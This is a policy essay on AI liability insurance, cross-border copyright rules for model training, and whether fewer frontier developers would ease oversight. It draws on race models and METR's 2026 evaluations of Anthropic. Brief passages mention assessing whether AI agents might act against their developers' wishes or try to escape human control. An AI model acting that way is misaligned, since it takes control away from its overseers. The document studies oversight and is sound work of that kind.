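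In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for nuclear accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, describes three layers of cover. Each plant operator carries its own insurance, the whole industry contributes to a second layer after an accident, and the government backs both. Under the Paris Convention, a nuclear treaty, Tran puts the amounts at a minimum of €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together.

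A July 2026 report sketches a version for AI, with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that insures AI agents, wrote it with other insurers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. At an illustrative premium of 5% a year, $500 million of insurance would cost $25 million annually. OpenAI plans to spend that much on compute about every five hours in 2026. A startup with $100 million would spend a quarter of that on premiums each year.

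Trout concedes that liability would make entry harder, but notes that scholars, including Vipra and Korinek, expected AI to produce natural monopolies anyway. That reply is weaker now that several developers compete at the frontier. Trout's better argument is that compulsory insurance keeps premiums down, because safe developers can't opt out and leave insurers with only the risky ones.

Making only developers liable would help small companies that build products on someone else's model, since they would owe nothing for a covered catastrophe. A lower liability cap makes the required insurance cheaper for newcomers but leaves more of the worst losses with the public. Trout doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would make them do less instead. Weil opposes any such liability cap because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe but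 not how to make a very capable AI system safe.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes a government program to cover risks that private insurers can't. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a compute threshold, and a survey of experts, including the developers, would set the fee according to risk. Small developers below the threshold would pay nothing. But a developer could train a frontier model only if it had taken part in the previous survey, so with yearly surveys a newcomer might have to wait up to a year. Developers that had taken part in several surveys could also get a small discount.

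### Making developers pay for one another

Friedman proposes that if one frontier developer can't pay the full damages from a catastrophe, the others should cover the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky that developer is, judged by measures such as compute, model size and AI revenue. US states have a similar arrangement for insurance companies, in which the surviving companies help pay a failed company's claims.

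A newcomer could comply easily at first because it would pay nothing before a disaster, but even its small share could then be a large bill. If a large developer caused a loss that exceeded its assets by $50 billion, a startup responsible for 1% of the shortfall would owe $500 million for an accident it had nothing to do with. Friedman suggests that developers could protect themselves from such bills by forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Contributions to the mutual would be another cost of entry.

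The arrangement could also help a startup win customers, since richer companies would help pay for the damage if it caused a disaster. For the same reason, those companies would want a say in how the startup operated. Friedman expects developers to monitor one another and agree on common safety practices, and would consider exempting those agreements from competition law. Large developers could use such an exemption to demand safety practices that a startup couldn't afford, but they would also have a legitimate reason to object if the startup was reckless.

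Friedman would normally make the responsible firm exhaust its own assets first, to discourage developers from relying on their rivals' money. The pool would still be too small for the worst cases. A reply in the discussion of Weil's proposal estimates that sharing liability among several defendants raises the maximum payment less than tenfold.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers use catastrophe bonds to pass on some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund and receive high interest. If a specified disaster happens, the fund pays out and the investors lose some or all of their money. AI Frontiers proposes similar bonds for AI, with interest that varies with an independent index of each developer's safety practices.

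Because the money is already in the fund, it would be available to victims even if the developer went bankrupt. This makes the bonds well suited to a small developer, but the amounts are low. The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year, for which investors would want interest of 10% to 14%. At those rates, five leading developers each paying $10 million a year could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million. Anthropic's copyright settlement was at least three times as large. According to the proposal, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

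A newcomer could probably comply if the cover it had to buy were proportional to its size. But the proposal also suggests that regulators could require a minimum amount of cover for a license. A $100 million minimum would cost $10 million to $14 million a year in interest. The developer would also have to pay for outside audits and publish information about its risks. Investors might demand a higher interest rate from a company with no track record. They would also have reason to be cautious about any AI developer's bond, because a disaster that triggered it would probably cause AI stocks to fall too.

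### Do insurers make their customers safer?

An insurer can reduce harm by inspecting customers, charging careful ones less, and refusing to cover those who don't meet its standards. But insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning customers take more risks because the insurer will pay. Whether insurance reduces harm overall depends on which effect is stronger.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout argues that insurers could improve safety at frontier developers. In Trout's view, developers invest too little in safety research because their competitors benefit from it too. An insurer that covers most of the industry would gain from fewer accidents at all of its customers, so it would have a reason to pay for such research. Car insurers funded crash tests for this reason. Trout works for AIUC, which did not fund the paper.

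Trout's main example is nuclear power, where insurers inspect plants. Insurers also estimated the risk of accidents better than the government did at first. By the 1970s, they expected one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report estimated one per 20,000 years.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study the cyber insurance market, are much more skeptical. According to CSIS's summary of their 2025 study, insurers competed on price instead of demanding better security, and enforced their requirements inconsistently. They may also have helped finance more attacks by reimbursing customers who paid ransoms. Trout accepts some of this criticism, noting that lawyers supplied by insurers have kept investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of carelessness. But Trout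 says insurers have since begun scanning customers' systems for weaknesses and agreed on some basic requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login.

The AI insurance market currently looks more like cyber insurance than nuclear insurance, because many companies with very different products are buying small policies from competing insurers. Trout agrees that private companies are unlikely to create the insurer that works best, a single specialized one that covers a few major developers for catastrophes. The government would have to encourage or require it. So the disagreement is partly about which market to expect, and the history of cyber insurance is better evidence of what insurers will do if governments don't intervene.

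Weil and Arnold (2025) say in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a draft report for California, that insurance probably won't work unless developers are liable for the harm. A developer that expects to owe nothing has no reason to pay a high premium, or to become safer to lower it.

Trout's preferred insurer could become a barrier to entry. If existing developers owned it as a mutual and the law required every developer to insure with it, they would control newcomers' access to the market. Trout notes that US competition law would not let the mutual exclude developers arbitrarily. The mutual might still set standards that suit its existing members, or charge newcomers more because they have no safety record. Without a mutual, Trout expects the largest companies to insure themselves through subsidiaries, called captives, while smaller rivals pay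 very high premiums or go without cover.

### Who could buy insurance in 2026

Most businesses still have some cover for accidents involving AI, often because their policies don't mention AI. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports AIUC's estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in ordinary policies not designed for them. Insurers might dispute claims under these policies, although courts tend to read unclear policies in the customer's favor.

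Insurers have been preparing to remove this cover. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites an April report that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover over an unproven accusation. An approved exclusion is not necessarily in force, and AIG, another large insurer, said it had no current plans to use the one it had filed. But a business that renews its policy in 2027 may no longer be covered for AI.

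CSIS warns in a paper that a lack of insurance could slow the use of AI. The paper recommends licensing independent verifiers of AI systems, and a nonprofit that promotes such verification sponsored it. Two insurance law scholars quoted in the paper, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think worries about insurance are exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialized market will develop. That market is now developing, but the policies it offers are small.

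| Insurance | Reported or estimated maximum | Share of a $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla AI, per customer | $25 million | 0.025% |
| AIUC, per customer | $50 million | 0.05% |
| OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks in 2025 | $300 million | 0.3% |
| Largest total cover for any company, in any industry | $20 billion | 20% |

These limits suit small companies better than frontier developers. A $50 million policy could save a startup from an ordinary lawsuit. But a startup may have trouble getting even a small policy, because insurers have little data for estimating its risks. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* points out that Armilla and AIUC both evaluate and insure AI models, so their evaluations aren't independent.

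Companies of any size are largely uninsured against catastrophes. Trout expects that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and that limits on each claim keep payouts for other disasters low. Aon, the broker that reportedly arranged OpenAI's insurance, has said the industry lacks the capacity to cover frontier developers. Insurers normally rely on most of their customers not having an accident at the same time, and Aon's main worry is that one mistake by a developer could cause thousands of losses at once, at every business that uses the same model.

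A law that required $1 billion of cover now would be a serious barrier to entry. OpenAI probably couldn't buy that much on the market, but it and Anthropic could each put $1 billion into a captive (an insurer owned by the company it insures) if the law allowed it. Both have reportedly considered using captives. A startup with $100 million couldn't do this, however safe its model was. Lawmakers could avoid creating this barrier by setting the required cover according to a model's dangerous capabilities and having a public program insure developers that private insurers turn away, though taxpayers would then share the risk of those developers' mistakes.

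## Developers beyond the reach of strict rules

A duty to buy insurance or license training data applies only to developers that a country's courts and regulators can reach. Developers elsewhere may avoid the cost, so a strict law can shift business to developers abroad as well as from small firms to large ones. Copyright offers the clearest comparison because countries treat AI training so differently.

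### Copyright rules in six jurisdictions

The 2019 directive that created the EU's text and data mining exception requires developers to have lawful access to the works they copy. The AI Act also requires developers that offer a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including owners' objections to mining, and to publish a summary of their training material. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork but not from these two duties.

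| Jurisdiction | Can a company train on protected works without a license? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, unless the owner has objected | Lawful access, plus the AI Act's two duties |
| Japan | Usually, and owners have no general right to opt out | The copying must not unreasonably harm the owner, for example by copying a database sold for AI training |
| Singapore | Yes, and a contract can't forbid it | Lawful access |
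| UK | Only for non-commercial research | Commercial developers probably need a license to train in the UK |
| India | No specific exception | It is unclear whether the general "fair dealing" rule covers training |
| China | No specific exception | Providers of public AI services must use lawful data and respect intellectual property |

Japan's rule, in force since 2019, is probably the easiest on small developers, who can usually train on public web pages without checking whether each owner objects. The EU exception is harder to follow because owners object in different ways. In 2024 a Hamburg court accepted that the exception can cover building a training dataset. But *GEMA v Suno*, by the law firm Bristows, notes that the court took an owner-friendly view of which objections count as machine-readable. A higher court upheld the ruling in December 2025.

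Some of these rules may change. In December 2024 the UK government proposed an exception like the EU's, then backed away after protests from musicians and writers. A year later, an Indian government committee proposed letting developers train on anything they can lawfully access, in return for a royalty on their revenue. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that the European Parliament is exploring whether to make developers buy licenses, although a senior member of the European Commission insists that the existing exception covers AI training.

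### Rulings in Munich, London and Luxembourg

German judges have been the strictest so far. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and songwriters. ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine songs, and the court concluded that the model contained copies of them. It held that the exception allows copying for analysis but not keeping whole works inside a model. OpenAI appealed in early December, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the appeal was still pending in August 2026.

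The same court went further on July 31, 2026, in a case against Suno, the American song generator. Suno had copied six songs from YouTube by bypassing the site's copy protection, and had trained its models in the United States. The court ruled that Suno infringed German copyright by storing the songs in a model on German servers and by generating recognizable versions of them. It then applied US law to the training, rejected fair use, and ordered Suno to stop using the six songs for training in the United States. Suno can still appeal.

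Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 3* (2026) criticizes the court for appointing no independent expert on the technology or on US law. GEMA had entered full lyrics as prompts and needed between 4 and 176 attempts per song to get the versions it showed the court. Most copyright owners couldn't get a similar order, because the court relied on a German statute that lets only collecting societies combine related claims in one court. The judgment runs to more than 130 pages for six songs, so proving the same thing for a large catalog would be very expensive.

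In London, Getty Images sued the British developer Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial, admitting it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Getty's remaining copyright claim was that bringing the model into the country was like importing a pirated copy. In November 2025 Justice Joanna Smith rejected this claim because Getty had conceded that the model didn't store copies of its photographs. But Smith accepted that an intangible thing such as a model can be an imported "article", and allowed Getty to appeal. The appeal hearing is set for November 10, 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). The lawyers Popple and Acton (2026) expected a decision within about two months of the hearing.

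The EU's Court of Justice could settle the law on AI training for every member state, but its first generative AI case may not do so. The Hungarian publisher Like Company says Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's news articles and reproduced them in answers. In an opinion on November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, found no evidence that Google had trained on these articles and advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, according to the court's summary, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

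Szpunar added that the exception generally permits training anyway. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that developers still may not take works from obvious pirate sites. The judges have yet to rule and don't have to follow his advice. If they do, they won't need to decide whether EU copyright law covers training abroad, which *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) discusses only hypothetically.

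### How developers can avoid a strict rule

If a country requires a license for every work in a training set, a developer based there could rent computers in Japan, train the model on them and bring home only the result. A small developer might need to do little more than choose a different cloud region. A frontier developer would find it harder, because it can't move a $38 billion data center. Relocation could therefore partly offset the advantage that strict copyright law gives large firms. There are no well-documented cases of a frontier developer moving its training to Japan or Singapore because of copyright. Stability AI apparently trained outside the UK, but it may have done so for other reasons.

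A strict rule can also help foreign developers that ignore it. If a startup in the strict country pays $5 million for licenses and a foreign rival pays nothing, the rival can charge less. The strict country could bar the rival's model from its market, but the startup would still be at a disadvantage everywhere else. Without such a ban, the rival could sell its model in the strict country even though training it there would have been illegal.

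The AI Act tries to prevent this by tying its copyright duties to sales in the EU. Under one of its recitals, developers must have a copyright policy wherever they trained their models, so that nobody gains an advantage in the EU from lower standards abroad. *Copyright the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) examines whether this extends EU law improperly beyond Europe's borders. The binding article requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, but it is unclear how much that demands of a developer that did all its copying in Texas, where that law may not apply. Complying with the Act does not protect a developer from lawsuits either. Suno tried that defense in Munich and failed.

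If Getty won its appeal, British law would apply to some training done abroad, but it would treat open-weight and closed models differently. Popple and Acton point out that Stability AI brings its model into the UK only when someone there downloads it. The web version stays on servers abroad, so it would presumably be lawful. A Getty victory could therefore restrict open-weight models while barely affecting a company like OpenAI, which could serve British customers from another country.

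Rules about a model's answers are harder to avoid than rules about its training, because the answers reach users in countries with strict rules wherever the model was trained. In Szpunar's view, a chatbot can infringe a publisher's rights if it retrieves an article and repeats it so closely that the user no longer needs the original. Google could not escape that rule by training Gemini in Japan. India's proposed royalty might also be hard to avoid, since it would depend on revenue.

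All of these rules depend on developers wanting to sell in the country. If compliance costs $20 million a year and a developer keeps 40% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers, it needs $50 million in annual sales there to break even. OpenAI would easily earn that in the EU, but a small foreign developer might stay away. A market access rule can therefore protect local developers from foreign rivals that ignore copyright, but leave customers with fewer suppliers.

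### Does strict copyright law hand the lead to China?

In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data and American ones lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". In July, President Donald Trump argued that American developers can't be expected to pay for every article or book they learn from, because China doesn't. The Justice Department made a similar argument in the New York Times case, in which OpenAI is a defendant and stands to benefit from that argument.

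China's written law is stricter than Japan's, but it seems to have posed little risk to Chinese developers. In a 2024 case about AI-generated pictures of the superhero Ultraman, a court in Guangzhou awarded 10,000 yuan, or about $1,400. The same year, the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed that it had trained a model on about 1.04 million books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library. In the US, statutory damages for that many eligible books would be at least $780 million, based on the minimum of $750 per work. But Meta and Anthropic also used pirate libraries, so developers in both countries have trained on much the same material.

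Chinese developers that sell to Americans can also face American lawsuits. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California in September 2025 over its video generator. The studios might struggle to collect damages in China, but a court order could still cut MiniMax off from its American customers.

American developers are ahead even though Chinese ones have had at least as much freedom to copy, and Japan has no frontier developer despite its permissive copyright law. This suggests that other things matter more than freedom to copy. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was chips, not money. Other Chinese developers, such as Z.ai and MiniMax, have far less money than OpenAI to spend on research computing. The comparison doesn't prove that a strict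 American law would be harmless, since American and Chinese developers have both mostly trained without licenses so far.

Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may explain why the gap isn't larger. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. If American developers had to pay for training data, a Chinese developer could get some of the data's benefit through distillation without paying for a license. That supports OpenAI's argument, but distillation could also let Chinese developers keep narrowing the gap even if American copyright law stayed lenient.

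The size of the handicap would depend on whether the law made data expensive or unavailable. Anthropic's compute budget has grown fourfold a year. If licenses took 10% of a budget growing at that rate, it would be about four weeks behind where it would otherwise have been. That is much less than the four-month lag in early 2026 of the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese. A law that kept American developers off the open web entirely would be far more damaging, because they couldn't buy a replacement. OpenAI's warning is plausible for that kind of law, although American developers would then have a strong reason to train in Japan.

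### What a country can inspect

In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator asked DeepSeek what personal data it had used for training. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But people in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model, and American cloud companies soon offered the model on their own servers.

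The same problem would be more serious with a dangerous capability. A regulator that can't reach a developer can't demand its internal test results, question its staff or make it fix a model before release. If the developer publishes the weights, the regulator can test the model itself, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. But by then anyone else can have the weights too, and even a cooperative developer couldn't recall them.

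Regulators can still act against local companies that host a foreign model or build products on it. Under the European Commission's guidance on the AI Act, a company that puts a model into a product for the EU market can take on the developer's duties if the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution. That gives the regulator a company to fine, but a small app company can't explain how another company trained its model. It may switch to a large supplier that accepts those duties.

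A strict law weakens oversight more if it shifts business to a foreign company than if it only moves training abroad. An American developer that trains in Japan still has managers, documents and customers in the United States, so American courts can order it to hand over evidence. If a Chinese developer replaces it at the frontier, the number of frontier developers stays the same, but American regulators can inspect one fewer of them.

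## Does a more concentrated industry make dangerous capabilities easier to oversee?

Suppose legal costs drove several developers out of the market, and one country's regulators had jurisdiction over all those still at the frontier. Oversight would improve only if the regulators could inspect the remaining developers more easily, or if those developers took more care once they had fewer rivals.

### Fewer places to inspect

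The most obvious benefit of concentration for oversight is that skilled inspectors, who are scarce, have fewer developers to assess. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent a month in early 2026 assessing the risk that AI agents inside leading developers would act against their employers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and covering forty developers instead of four would have been much harder.

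Even so, the staff needed would be small by a government's standards. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's later study of one question at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. Permanent teams of that size would employ 20 people across eight developers, or about 118 across all 47 developers in the OECD's count. A government could pay for either, but it might struggle to find 118 people who understand frontier models and don't work for a developer.

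Fewer developers also means fewer sets of model weights to steal. If each developer has a 5% chance a year of having its weights stolen (an invented figure), the chance that at least one theft occurs in a year is 40% with ten developers and 14% with three. Richer developers can probably afford better security too. But this protection lasts only until someone publishes an open-weight model with the same capabilities, which has recently taken months.

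The developers that leave may also not be the ones that most worry regulators. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A copyright ruling in New York would affect few of these programs.

### The race model

Concentration could also make developers more careful, because a developer that fears losing to a rival may skip tests. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of this problem.

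In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Teams don't care who wins when e is 0, but when e is 1 they consider losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting precautions.

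The simplest case is one in which no team knows any team's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut brings an expected gain of εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely for nothing. This costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

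s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the right-hand side is 1 or more. The risk of disaster is 1 − s. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
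| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this example, fewer teams means less risk in every column. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

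In this model, reducing the enmity between teams also lowers the risk. In the formula above, e and n appear only as a product, so halving the enmity reduces the risk exactly as much as halving the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

Their most surprising result is that information makes the race more dangerous. A leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut precautions to stay ahead. This complicates oversight because a developer that publishes its test results informs its rivals as well as the public. A regulator could receive the results in confidence, but then the public would have to trust the regulator.

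Real developers publish benchmark scores and watch one another closely, so the last column is probably the most realistic. There, the winner's safety depends only on its lead over the second-best team. If the leader's capability is 1.6, the runner-up's is 1.3 and e is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, however many weaker teams there are. More teams raise the risk only by making a close runner-up more likely. A legal cost that drives out the weakest developers would therefore leave the risk unchanged. The law would have to remove the runner-up to reduce the risk, and legal costs seldom drive out a company with billions of dollars.

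The model leaves out a lot, since its race has one winner and one finish, and nobody inspects the teams. In reality, developers release new AI models every few months, and the developer in second place can also cause a disaster.

### Later models and an experiment

*To regulate or not* (2019) models the race as many rounds, in each of which a team chooses to be safe or to be faster and unsafe. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a version in which an unsafe team earns nothing if others find out. Otherwise, teams split the market in proportion to their speed. If two safe teams each get half, one that doubles its speed by skipping precautions gets two-thirds. Ignoring the cost of precautions and the risk of a disaster, an unsafe team can expect to earn less than a safe one once the chance of discovery exceeds 25%. Good inspections can therefore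 partly substitute for having fewer rivals.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people playing such a game often chose the unsafe option, even when the maximum private risk was 90%, and that falling behind pushed them toward it. A game is a weak guide to what a company's board would do, but the result suggests that a market with three developers could still be dangerous if one of them were falling behind.

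*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Gan (2026), presents the most detailed recent model. It covers the period between the first AI that automates machine learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. Arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any developer wipes out all of them.

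| Developers | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| All bound by a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75% figure as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the table is not evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is more useful for comparing rows. Going from five developers to two lowers the risk by 28 percentage points, but two racing developers are still far more dangerous than any number of developers bound by a common rule. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also describes how a reckless race can start with only two teams.

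Gan's model also casts doubt on the argument that large firms are safer because they can spend more on safety. Law professor Daryl Lim makes a version of that argument in PYMNTS's *Generative AI Forces Copyright and Antitrust to Collide*, where he says the scale that makes AI systems more reliable and safe also entrenches their makers, which he calls a paradox. In Gan's model, raising every developer's safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute lowers the risk only from 75% to 54%, partly because developers respond by racing faster.

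Gan calculates that if every developer immediately published its capability findings, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. This is compatible with the apparently contrary result from Armstrong and colleagues, because developers share different information in the two models. In theirs, a leader learns only that its rival is close, which gives it a reason to hurry. A leader in Gan's model has no such reason, because its rival will immediately copy its work. Gan's result leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the same findings.

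*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing is a bad choice even for a selfish racer, because it adds risks and provokes opponents. If that is right, persuading a few executives not to race might achieve more than having fewer of them.

### What evaluators could see in 2026

Frontier AI development is already concentrated enough to test whether outsiders can oversee a few large developers. METR's work at Anthropic is the best-documented case, and its results are mixed.

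In May, METR (2026) said publicly that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have redacted or vetoed their review but did neither. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

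METR had much better access for its November assessment, which included about fifteen interviews with staff and internal data on compute, headcount and AI use. Its only compensation was free use of Anthropic's models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster.

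The access still revealed something the public could not have learned otherwise. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report in August said its research had accelerated by a factor of less than two. The private version gave an estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

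Rivalry seems to have both helped and hurt this kind of oversight. Anthropic cited competition as its reason for the redactions, so a developer with no close rivals might have less reason to withhold information. But rivalry also spread the practice of admitting evaluators. Anthropic pledged in September to give them roughly the same access as employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised to match it. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

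Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this kind of imitation a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies usually then became more interested in the same practices. Amodei has an obvious stake in this account, but it fits what happened with evaluators. The tactic depends on researchers having several employers to choose from.

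In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, because some of its staff have strong social ties to AI developers' employees and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions address money but not friendships or control over access.

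Concentration makes the last problem worse. If there are only four frontier developers, an evaluator can't easily afford to lose access to one, so it may soften a report to keep the relationship. With forty developers, it would still have plenty of work after losing one. A legal right of access would largely solve this problem, however many developers there were.

Even with perfect access, evaluators would still face a scientific problem. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on evaluators' opaque judgments. If the methods are unsettled, having four developers instead of eight would give evaluators more time for each developer but wouldn't improve their tests.

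Employees can also warn outsiders about a danger, but they may lose their jobs for it. A dismissed researcher who wants to keep studying frontier models from the inside has few other possible employers, and would have fewer in a more concentrated industry.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic also provided a rare example of a leading developer slowing down. On November 30, its CEO, Amodei, disclosed that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

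The delay shows that a rich developer can choose caution despite close competition, but it probably gained very little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

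Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help develop the next. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks if the policy continued throughout the period of fastest progress. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes for the whole industry, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

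Gan's model gives a similar result for a developer that acts alone. If one of three developers cut its research to the level set by the common rule, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their compute. This would achieve 27% of the risk reduction from a rule that bound all three.

Fewer American rivals might let Anthropic wait longer, but Chinese competition would limit the delay. Amodei says leading American developers are a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An American law that left only one domestic developer would not remove its Chinese competitors.

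### Agreements between rivals

A few developers can negotiate a common limit more easily than dozens can. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to set up internal controls and a team to check them, use an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. But the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so it doesn't slow the race in Gan's model.

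Antitrust law makes a stronger agreement risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits rivals from agreeing to restrain competition unreasonably. As Lim explains, a plaintiff has to prove that companies made an agreement, not just that they independently made similar decisions. Anthropic could therefore lawfully delay its training, and OpenAI could lawfully notice and do the same. If their executives had arranged a six-week delay by phone, a court might treat it as an agreement to keep better products from customers.

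US courts condemn price-fixing almost automatically but judge many other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. Safety does not necessarily count as a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings.

The antitrust risk therefore depends on the type of agreement. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that qualifying research ventures and work on technical standards fall under the rule of reason. Developers that agreed on how to test whether models can help with biological weapons would have a good defense, because they would still be free to compete. A joint limit on research would be much harder to defend, though it reduces risk the most in Gan's model. A law firm that Gan cites says that even the accord, under which the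 companies will meet regularly to set standards, may raise antitrust concerns.

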